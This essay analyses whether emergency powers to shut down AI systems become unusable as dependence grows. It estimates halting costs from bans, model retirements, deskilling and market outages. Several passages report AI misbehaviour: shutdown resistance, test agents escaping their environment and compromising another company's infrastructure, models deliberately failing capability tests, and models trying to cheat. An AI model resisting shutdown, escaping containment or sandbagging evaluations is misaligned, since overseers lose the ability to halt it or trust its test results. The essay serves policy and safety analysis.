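# Why emergency powers to shut down AI systems may become unusable as dependence on them grows

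## The argument that a shutdown power will go unused

Officials new to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to ask whether they could just unplug a system that became too dangerous. Oliver Sourbut writes in *Can't we just unplug it?* that staff at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked him this when he came to discuss AI risks. Lawmakers have started to respond with shutdown powers. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that the European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, and that members of the US Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

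*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) grants that, in many settings, an operator who knows which machines a model runs on can stop it by disconnecting them or revoking its permissions. The worry is that later, when AI systems run power grids, markets or military operations, the switch would still work and somebody would still have the right to use it, but the loss from using it would be so great that nobody would give the order.

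An *override power* is the legal or technical ability to stop or restrict an AI system against the wishes of those who run or use it. Its *holder* is the person or body entitled to use it, such as a minister, regulator or military commander. A *halt* is any order that stops the system, fully or partly, temporarily or permanently. The *halting cost* is everything lost because of that order until people or other machines are doing the work again.

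*Dependence* means reliance on a system whose work nobody can quickly do another way, regardless of how heavily the system is used. A translation agency may send every document through one AI model and still not depend on it, if the agency could switch to a rival's model by the afternoon. An ambulance service that has laid off its dispatchers may depend on a scheduling system that handles only a few dozen calls a day.

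The argument depends mostly on the last pair of terms. *Nominal authority* is the right on paper to order a halt. *Effective authority* is the ability to order a halt and carry it out with consequences the holder will accept. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the machines, but finds intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. No statute changes and no official gives up any authority, so an inspector who read only the rules would find the power intact.

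### The argument step by step

Most writers who make this argument do so in a sentence or two. The full argument has six steps, each followed in brackets by the section that tests it.

1. AI systems take over work that other people and organisations rely on (*What it costs to switch an AI system off*).
2. The means of doing that work without AI decay: staff leave or lose practice, firms scrap the older equipment, and nobody keeps the procedures up to date (*Fallbacks that lower the cost of a halt*).
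3. The halting cost therefore rises (*What it costs to switch an AI system off*).
4. A holder orders a halt only if the expected harm of leaving the system running exceeds the halting cost (*When a decision-maker would choose to halt*).
5. So past some level of dependence nobody orders a halt (*Three halts of 2026*, *Partial halts and selective halts* and *Automatic halts and shutdown laws*).
6. So the override power stops being a safeguard (*Whether an unused shutdown power still protects anyone*).

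Only steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. The others are supposed to follow from them, but it is not clear that they do. If *C* is the halting cost, *H* is the harm that a dangerous system would do if it kept running, and *p* is the probability of that harm, then step 4 is the rule that a holder halts only when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. A rising *C* makes halts rarer if *p* × *H* stays the same. But the process that raises *C* will probably raise *H* as well, since a system that runs a power grid can do far more damage than one that drafts letters. Step 5 therefore needs the further claim, which its defenders seldom state, that the halting cost grows faster than the expected harm.

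There may be good reasons to believe that claim. The harm from a halt is usually near and fairly certain, and the people it would affect can be named, while the probability of the danger may be disputed. But these reasons concern how holders of the power judge risks, not dependence itself, and a holder who judged differently might still act. Governments ordered halts in 2026, including the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude, so step 5 can at most describe a degree of dependence that those governments had not reached.

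The move from step 5 to step 6 also has a gap, because a power that nobody uses could still influence the people who run AI systems if they think someone might use it.

### From Butler to Joy

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes how giving up machines becomes more harmful as people come to depend on them. The narrator finds a country that has destroyed its machinery, and he reads the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise argues that machines evolve much as species do, and that they go from servant to master by steps too small to notice. It says that people already suffer terribly if they stop tending their machines, and that if every machine vanished at once, along with the knowledge of how to build more, the human race would be extinct within six weeks.

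Butler's treatise-writer concludes that people should switch the machines off while they still can, not that they never will. The Erewhonians follow his advice. They fight a civil war that halves the population, then scrap everything invented in the preceding 271 years. So in the oldest of these texts the shutdown goes ahead, and the country survives it because people can fall back on the tools that remain. A satire is not evidence of how governments behave, but Butler at least separated the claim that a shutdown becomes more damaging from the claim that nobody will carry it out.

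The mathematician Norbert Wiener took up Butler's prediction almost ninety years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning. People may be free in theory to criticise such a machine, he wrote, but not understand how it works until long after it has finished its task. To intervene in time they need information as well as a switch, and with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory that machines run for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

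Wiener's argument adds to step 4. A holder can weigh only the harm they know about, so if *p* looks small until late, a worthwhile halt will not look worthwhile. This is not yet an argument about dependence, since Wiener's factory owner would gladly have stopped.

The key text for step 2 is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written ELIZA, an early conversational program. In a passage that the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes on Edge, Weizenbaum observed that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He called this virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity may be an irreversible commitment. On his account, post-war society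 had not needed the computer to survive, but governments and businesses embraced it and then needed it to survive in the form it had helped to give them.

That claim goes further than saying that old skills fade. Even a firm that kept its former staff might be unable to go back, because the firm they knew how to run no longer exists. But Weizenbaum's remark is nearly a tautology. It implies that a thoroughly enmeshed system is hard to remove, but not how many systems become that enmeshed or how fast.

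David Collingridge's dilemma of control, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), adds time to the argument. People can easily steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. In the notation above, *p* and *C* rise together. Collingridge comes closest to filling the gap between steps 4 and 5, because he gives a reason why the evidence for a halt and the damage a halt would do might grow at the same pace, so that the right moment never arrives. He still thought the problem could be managed, and he advised decision-makers, who will often be wrong about a new technology, to prefer choices that are easy to correct.

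The bleakest version of this argument came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted it in *Wired* when Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for any human to make. He does not expect humanity to hand over power deliberately, or the machines to seize it, but by then people cannot turn the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide".

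Kaczynski's argument adds an account of how dependence could arise without anybody choosing it, through a long series of delegations that each looked sensible. It also makes *C* larger. If a halt would kill everyone, *C* is as large as any harm the machines could do, and step 5 follows without comparing the two. This depends on his opening assumption, which is much stronger than anything in the six steps. Systems that fall short of it may be very expensive to halt, but halting them would not be suicidal, so *C* would again have to be compared with the harm they could do.

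Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he found "some merit in the reasoning" and thought he had to confront it. He was more alarmed, though, by the ability of robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology to replicate themselves. He also took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis responded to Kurzweil's forecast of a merger between people and robots by saying the changes would come gradually and everyone would get used to them. This would be a weak answer to Kaczynski, because the drift into dependence he described happens through people getting used to gradual change.

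### Recent statements about AI

The newer literature places dependence among other obstacles to a shutdown. Sourbut lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- *Rapidity*: the system gains power or impact faster than people can react.
- *Imperceptibility*: people fail to notice its power or its harmful ends.
- *Robustness*: it has no single point of failure to attack.
- *Dependence*: other valuable things rest on it.
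- *Defence*: it has weapons, hacking ability, persuasion or legal protection on its side.
- *Expansionism*: it copies itself or keeps growing.

Enough of any one of them will do, in his view, though he does not offer the list as complete.

Removing a system that much else relies on causes collateral damage, which makes the decision-maker less willing to remove it. He adds a point that the six steps leave out, which is that the damage falls on particular people, who then have a reason to fight the removal. This is why he asks who the "we" in "can we unplug it?" is supposed to be. He compares the climate, where the case for cutting fossil energy is relatively clear but agreement has still been hard to reach. Step 4 pictures one holder weighing the costs of a halt against its benefits. A real holder may find that the costs fall on groups with lobbyists and votes, while the benefits are spread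 over everybody.

Sourbut also expects emotional attachment, and what he regards as misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems, to create perhaps as much pressure against unplugging as economics does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis from systems engineering to AI, also identifies both economic and non-economic pressures. Controllers may see that they ought to take a system offline but be unwilling to do so because revenue depends on it, critical services would fail, powerful investors resist, or they have staked their own reputations on the project.

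Only some of this is dependence as defined above. A minister whose career rests on an AI programme may refuse to halt it even when a replacement is ready and the public would lose nothing. This reluctance can leave an override power unused, just as the prospect of serious harm from a shutdown can, but a better fallback would not remove it. The two motives will be hard to tell apart, because a holder protecting a reputation has every reason to talk about harm to the public instead.

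Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might threaten human survival, even though nobody knows how probable that is. One of their answers to the question "Why can't we just unplug it?" is that once AI is part of power grids, communication networks and global finance, shutting it down might disrupt civilisation. They give this answer a single sentence, with no example or estimate, and acknowledge that their scenarios may never happen. It is best read as the most extreme form of step 3, and it adds no evidence for that step.

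Sienicki and Sienicki write that the simple belief in an off switch assumes people will identify the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines only the last of these conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the outcome is "not inevitable", and the remedies they name (independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures) all act on step 2. If organisations maintain other ways of doing the work, halting the AI system need not become more harmful.

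They also write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors. Four are the abilities to locate the process, observe it, isolate it, and find someone with effective authority over it. The other two are how much important services depend on the system and whether an independent fallback is available. They do not specify the function or offer a way to measure its inputs, so it serves as a checklist and cannot show where the point in step 5 lies. It does bring out that extra copies of the same AI system, which keep a service running when one copy fails, also make the dangerous process harder to interrupt, so they are no substitute for an independent fallback.

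### Cases where the switch itself fails

Much of the writing about shutting down AI concerns a different problem, systems that resist shutdown. The usual argument is that an AI system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, so a capable one might disable its off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes research on designing agents that accept shutdown from the claim that shutdown resistance is a reason to fear human extinction, and finds that this claim needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

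The six steps do not depend on how that dispute ends. Even a perfectly obedient system can be too disruptive to halt, and completely solving the problem of resistance would not reduce that disruption.

Shutdown can also fail because nobody can find the system, or because it exists in too many copies to stop. Druzin and colleagues imagine an AI that spreads its code across the internet like a virus, so that no central switch exists. A milder case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez notes that OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, whoever had the right to halt the agents at their source lacked the knowledge to do it, however willing they might have been.

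The record of past incidents mostly shows missing powers, not unused ones. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed beforehand. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have stopped it, they lacked legal authority or technical capacity. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The large number of systems left running is therefore no evidence that a shutdown power will go unused. The findings hardly refute that argument either, because it concerns a deeper dependence than most of these incidents can have involved.

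Switches also go unused for reasons other than dependence. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them had the right to press, and he died ten days later. Pressing it would have caused them almost no inconvenience. A case supports the six steps only if someone with a working switch knew of the danger and held back because of the harm a halt would have caused.

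## What it costs to switch an AI system off

The harm a halt does depends mostly on how much work stops and how long it takes people to get that work going again. A rough formula for the halting cost is

*C* = *L* × *T* + *D*

*L* is the value of the work lost each day, minus whatever staff can do by hand. *T* is the number of days until people or another system have taken over. *D* covers losses that do not build up day by day, such as an accident during the changeover or a customer who leaves for good. Heavier use usually raises *L* but may leave *T* and *D* unchanged.

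The number of scans a hospital puts through an AI system does not show how much a shutdown would disrupt it. Suppose two hospitals each put 10,000 scans a month through such a system. In one, radiologists still read every scan, and the software only moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. If a regulator halts it, some urgent patients wait longer that week. The other hospital has let the software clear normal scans by itself for years and has not replaced the radiologists who retired. A halt there creates a backlog that grows until the hospital has recruited replacements, which could take many months.

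### The Italian ChatGPT ban

One real halt gave researchers a chance to estimate *L*. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and it lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Economists could compare Italian developers with those in nearby countries because programmers leave an unusually good record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code that timestamps every change.

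Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 professional GitHub users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. That figure measures only the chance that a developer released a finished version of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4 percent. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and releases were back to normal within days.

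The same economists replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days, though Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that novices lose time to ChatGPT's mistakes because they struggle to spot them, but admit that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

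Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period, covering the eight weeks before it, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. They used data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge them, by 6.4 percent. It also lowered the rate at which developers took up new programming languages by 8.4 percent. They found that novices' productivity benefited most from access, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

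The difference in timing may explain the disagreement. A programmer who loses a tool on Friday can probably spend the next week finishing half-done work, and a novice may even concentrate better. Over a month, slower debugging and unanswered questions start to add up. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimates, the novices' improvement shrinks after the second business day. If this is right, *L* is not constant, and a four-week halt costs more than seven times as much as a four-day halt.

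Even so, 6.4 percent is a modest loss, and a similar ban would probably cause a larger one now. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few firms can have reorganised around it. Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for virtual private networks, which let users appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested the effect of such workarounds on their results and concluded that it was small. But because alternatives were readily available, the Italian case still measures the loss of one tool among several.

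### How long a replacement takes

AI companies regularly retire old models, and every program that calls a retired model has to move to another one or stop working. Retirements therefore provide evidence about *T*. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had said they would shut down. Two coders checked a sample of 300 changes and judged 62 percent to be genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the estimates to allow for the rest.

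About 82 percent of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move was 39 days after it. That delay does not measure downtime. Among genuine late moves, the coders classed 40 percent as repairs to a product in use and 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of anything breaking. Some of these programs were probably sitting idle. But the longest delays are missing from the data, because an owner who gave up on a broken program left no migration for Kim to count.

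The work of replacing a model depended heavily on how developers had built it into their software. For programs that only sent the model a prompt and used the answer, the median change added 6 lines of code. It added 63 where the model used tools or acted as an agent, and 155 where it drew on a store of documents. Where developers had fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on their own data, the median was 693 lines across 14 files, because the tuning is lost with the model. There were only 62 fine-tuned cases, and lines of code are a crude measure of effort. But even if all these programs sent the same number of requests a day, developers would have far more to rebuild in the fine-tuned ones.

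Longer notice also led to far fewer late moves. When Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' warning before retiring three older Claude models, between 86 and 98 percent of the moves came late. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, only 13 percent did. An emergency halt comes with no warning, which probably puts *T* near the long end of Kim's range, although people do hurry when something important has broken. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, developers made 25 times as many of these moves as in a typical earlier week.

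### Skills that fade while the system runs

People who take over from a halted system may do the work worse than they did before it was introduced. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals have introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software after they had got used to it.

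One study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients rather than 145.

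The study was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of the drop. Little other work has tested the result, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in this study. If the finding holds, it matters a great deal for the halting cost, because the decline appeared within three months and among people who had kept their jobs. Most accounts of dependence, including Weizenbaum's, describe organisations reshaping themselves around a machine over many years. In that case, a halt would have left patients at the Polish centres worse off than before the software came, even though the centres still had all their doctors and equipment.

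Switching off an AI system can do more harm over time even if its use stays flat. A hospital might use the software on half its patients both this year and next, but by the second year its doctors may be worse at examining patients without it.

The evidence on office work is weaker and less alarming. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, to go without the models for four working days and keep a diary. They searched more slowly, accepted lower standards in their writing, and put tasks off. One said she would not have joined the study with a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. But several said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

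Ten volunteers who know they will get their tools back on the fifth day cannot show what a long halt would do. Their diaries do suggest that short halts do little harm because much of the work is delayed rather than lost, and the participants could wait. People who run a hospital ward or a power station cannot put off their work for days.

### Infrastructure: physical damage that spreads

Electricity supply is the clearest example of work that cannot be paused. Generators have to match demand continuously. If they don't, protective equipment disconnects lines and power stations, which puts more strain on the rest. A blackout then stops water pumps, trains, card payments and phone masts, whose operators may never have used the halted AI system. Most of the cost of such a halt falls under *D* in the formula, and the system's users may bear only a small part of it.

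Shutting down an AI system that monitors a power grid could leave the grid's operators unaware of what is happening on it, as a software failure did in 2003. That August, the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators noticing. Over the next two hours they missed the loss of several transmission lines, and the blackout that followed reached about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software failure was not the only cause, since lines were sagging into trees that the company should have cut back. But the operators still had their full authority and their switches, and lacked only the information they needed to use them.

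A halt differs from that failure, which nobody knew about, because somebody orders it. Operators who know when the shutdown will happen can bring in extra staff, start reserve generators and hand over one region at a time. The cost therefore depends heavily on how fast the holder of the power needs the system to stop. This is a particular problem for emergency powers, because the more urgent the danger, the less time there is for a careful handover.

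Connected software can also keep running on bad information after an AI system is shut down. About 8 percent of the genuine migrations in Kim's study involved silent failures, in which a program returned an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer instead of reporting that the model was missing. One program for identifying dog breeds started to answer "Golden Retriever" every time. This would be harmless in a pet app, but a scheduling program that received yesterday's demand forecast instead of an error message could do real damage before anyone traced the cause.

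Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures may strike many institutions together if they all rely on the same models or infrastructure. Halts can do the same. If a regulator stops a model that ten utilities use, all ten lose it at once and none has help to spare, whereas if each used a different system, neighbouring utilities could help the one affected.

Some uses of AI in infrastructure can be halted at little cost. Utilities forecast demand long before they had machine learning, and one that lost its machine-learning forecasts could run more reserve generators for a few weeks and pay for the extra fuel. Halting is a serious problem when the AI system controls equipment directly, faster than a person could, and the utility has built or run the network on the assumption that the system will always be available.

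### Finance: markets without a key system

When prices fall too sharply, an exchange can trigger a circuit breaker, which suspends trading for everyone and gives people time to think. In the presentation *AI and financial stability*, the London School of Economics economist Jon Danielsson (2025) argues that AI systems cannot be switched off in this way because other systems depend on them to function, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Several institutions may also be running AI systems that interact with one another, and these systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

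A circuit breaker freezes the whole market, so nobody can trade against a firm that has stopped. If an authority turned off one widely used AI system and left the market open, the firms that relied on it would still hold their investments and debts but would have lost the means of managing them. Some might sell everything they could to be safe. If the system had been offering to buy and sell at quoted prices, other traders might find nobody to trade with.

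The authority may not know which of these things would happen. All its data come from a market in which the system was running, so they don't show whether rivals would step in to quote prices once it was gone. The authority could test this by switching the system off in calm conditions, but the result would be poor evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

Officials may also have little time to estimate the cost of a shutdown. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because firms that use the same data and react quickly benefit from doing what others do. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* describes stress unfolding in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. If nobody could estimate the cost of a shutdown in a week, estimating it in ten minutes is even harder.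 A cautious official might well assume the worst and leave the system on, even if the market would have coped without it.

Outages are the nearest thing to a test of switching an AI system off. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell when ChatGPT went down. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 6 percent on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to read it. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found a similar drop of 5.6 percent in trading by small investors by comparing five-minute intervals inside and outside the outages.

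The market remained orderly during the ChatGPT outages. Cheng and colleagues found that returns varied less and that trades moved prices less in the short run. They take this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading, and their other results suggest that prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run when investors have ChatGPT. The harm was therefore the loss of some useful research for a few hours.

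This is reassuring only about the kind of AI that investors were using in 2023. Investors used ChatGPT to help them read company reports, and during an outage they could read the reports themselves or trade the next day. Danielsson's argument concerns systems that the market needs to function, so chatbot outages cannot test it. Qiang Cheng, one of the economists behind the outage study, told Lee that fears of a market shutdown from the failure of a single tool are unwarranted because the large institutions use several competing ones. He also warned that if nearly everyone relied on one tool, the market would have only one voice.

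### Defence and competition: the cost of stopping alone

Part of the cost of switching off an AI system arises only because competitors keep using theirs. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* argues that a bank which deploys AI gains an immediate advantage that forces its competitors to follow. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds adopting generative AI earned annualised abnormal returns (returns above what the risks they took would predict) 2 to 4 percent higher than funds that did not. If a regulator ordered one of these funds to stop using generative AI, that fund would fall behind the others. An order covering all of them would avoid this, although investors might lose some research.

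The Italian ban was a halt of the first kind, since Italian firms lost ChatGPT while their foreign competitors kept it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9 percent during the ban. This is much bigger than the loss of output among programmers. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and in April 2023 nobody knew whether the ban would last a month or several years, so the 9 percent is best read as a measure of how much investors feared Italian firms being cut off while their rivals were not.

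In defence, most of the harm from switching AI off is this relative loss. An army needs to plan an operation in an hour only if its enemy can. Suppose that AI has cut the time both sides need from a day to an hour. If both stop using it, the balance between them returns to roughly what it was, but if only one stops, that side needs a day to plan its response to an opponent that needs an hour.

The harm from shutting down a military AI system can change overnight, even if the system itself stays the same. In peacetime, an army that shut down a planning tool might only have slower exercises. During a war, the same shutdown could cause it to lose a battle, and an enemy who learned of the shutdown could attack that day. A commander would want to keep it secret, which makes it difficult to warn allies or consult the people who depend on the system.

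Two rivals could in principle lose less from a shutdown by agreeing to halt together. But neither could easily check whether the other had complied, because computers look the same from outside whether or not they are running a model. Each would have to plan for the possibility that it was stopping alone.

### Attachment to a particular system

All these losses are smaller when a good replacement is ready, but a user who is attached to one particular model may not want a replacement. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's manner. OpenAI brought it back, but later retired it.

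For most purposes, people lost almost nothing when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, because GPT-5 was available at once and could draft the same emails. But GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4o for people who had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI restored the model after they protested, which shows that a fairly small loss can reverse a shutdown if the people who suffer it are loud enough. It later retired GPT-4o, so such a reversal need not be permanent. OpenAI also had little reason to hold out in August, since keeping an old model running endangered nobody in any obvious way. A regulator that had shut down a model because it was dangerous would find it much harder to give in, and would probably find it harder to explain the danger to users.

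It is unclear how common such attachment is. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studied Reddit discussions of a global ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found emotional attachment mixed with practical reliance. People who discuss an outage on Reddit are likely those who minded it most. Oh and colleagues deliberately left attachment out of their study and chose participants only by how much they relied on language models for practical tasks.

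### Whether the cost always rises with use

The AI industry regularly switches off heavily used models, so step 3 of the argument should not be read as saying that the halting cost rises with use. As Kim notes, OpenAI plans to retire six of its models together on 23 October 2026, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some of these were once the most widely used language models in the world. The halting cost is manageable because OpenAI gave about six months' notice and has newer models to offer.

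A new model can also be shut down with little disruption, because in the weeks after its release few developers have built anything on it and the model it replaced is usually still running. Stopping a model in those weeks would be a way around Collingridge's dilemma, but only if testing uncovers a dangerous ability that early.

Wide use also attracts competitors, which should shorten *T*. Kim's data are a little discouraging, since only 8 percent of the developers who named a new model had moved to a different provider. About 70 percent stayed with the company that had just retired their old model, and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside it. But a company that retires a model usually recommends a successor, so most developers had no reason to look elsewhere. If a regulator halted all of one company's models, developers would have to switch providers, and those with simple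 programs could probably do so in an afternoon. Rival companies might not have enough computing capacity to take them all.

Competition lowers the cost of halting an AI system only while the competitors keep running. Suppose two models are interchangeable and each has half the users. Halting either one costs very little, because its users can move to the other, but if both are halted, users lose everything the two models did for them. A joint halt can therefore cost many times the sum of the two separate halts. Adding up the costs of outages in which one service fails and the rest stay up won't give the cost of a joint halt.

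A halt that covered every advanced model would also remove some of the tools developers use to replace an AI system. In Kim's study, 43 percent of the changes included a credit to an AI coding assistant, so many developers were already using one AI system to help replace another. Without these assistants, they would have to write the 693 lines themselves.

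## When a decision-maker would choose to halt

Meteorologists have a standard rule for deciding when a precaution is worth its cost, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström's work in 1922. A road authority can pay to salt the roads tonight or risk a much larger loss from accidents if ice forms. It should salt them if the probability of ice exceeds the cost of salting divided by the loss. In Palmer and Richardson's example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a 10 percent chance of bad weather is enough to justify a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss.

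A halt is a precaution of the same kind, except that it may prevent only part of the harm. If *e* is the share of the harm that a halt would avert, the holder should halt when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*)

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*, which is how likely the danger must be before a halt is worth the losses it causes. Step 4 of the argument used the simplest case, where a halt averts all of the harm (*e* = 1).

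Often *e* will be smaller. Perez imagines an AI agent that controls a country's electricity supply and diverts power to its own computing, which takes down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and people go short of water for days. The size of *e* also depends on the kind of halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI laboratories should go, separates the danger of running a model from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause in research removes only the second danger, so if a government pauses research because the model already in use is dangerous, *e* is close to zero.

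### Two examples of growing dependence

The numbers below are invented and only show how the threshold moves. Let *D* now stand for the level of dependence (in the previous section it was one-off losses). Suppose *e* is 1 and the harm at stake is *H* = 100 + 5*D*, so a system could do some damage even if nobody depended on it, and more as it took on more work. The halting cost is 2*D* in the first example and 0.05*D*² in the second.

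| Dependence | Harm at stake | Halting cost 2*D* | Threshold | Halting cost 0.05*D*² | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 20 | 13% | 5 | 3% |
| 50 | 350 | 100 | 29% | 125 | 36% |
| 200 | 1,100 | 400 | 36% | 2,000 | 182% |

In the first example, the threshold rises and then levels off without passing 40 percent, because each extra unit of dependence adds 2 to the halting cost and 5 to the harm. A holder who was 45 percent sure of the danger would order a halt at any level of dependence, even though the halting cost is far higher at a dependence of 200 than at 10.

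In the second example, a halt does less harm at first but soon does much more. The harm might grow this way if the systems and services that rely on the AI also came to rely on one another, so that each new one made a halt worse for the rest. The threshold reaches 100 percent when *D* is about 117. Beyond that point, the holder would leave the system running even if they were certain it was dangerous.

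A decision-maker would rule out halting entirely only if the damage from halting outgrew the harm that a halt could still prevent. It is not enough for that damage to rise without limit. If a halt averted only 30 percent of the harm, the threshold in the first example would also reach 100 percent, at a dependence of 60.

Nobody has measured which example is closer to reality. One reason to expect the steeper curve, given in the previous section, is that halting two interchangeable models together can cost many times as much as halting each separately. But the connections that spread the cost of a halt would also spread the damage from a dangerous system, so *H* may curve upwards as well.

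### Ambiguous evidence and the price of waiting

A holder does not know *p* and has to estimate it from tests and alarms that are sometimes wrong. Suppose one system in a hundred is dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous systems and 5 percent of the harmless ones. A flagged system then has only about a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, because harmless systems are so much more common. In the first example, that is high enough for the holder to halt the system when dependence is 10. When dependence is 50, the chance would have to be 29 percent, so the holder would leave the system running after the same alarm.

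A second alarm, independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 77 percent, and the holder would halt in both cases. But repeating a test does not make the results independent. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, and a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat. If a model can affect the results, ten reassuring tests may provide little more evidence than one. There may also be no clear alarm. In one of Perez's scenarios, an ordinary assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, and no single step would justify stopping it.

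Someone who holds the power to halt an AI system but is unsure whether to use it will be tempted to wait. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises a respectable economic argument for waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to change course is valuable when new information may arrive. In 1994, Dixit and Pindyck compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, and concluded that people should require a higher expected payoff before they commit.

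Whether this favours waiting depends on which choice is harder to undo. A regulator can lift a halt after a week, with some permanent losses, but cannot undo a disaster. Climate policy raises the same problem, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. The empirical studies it cites mostly favour acting early.

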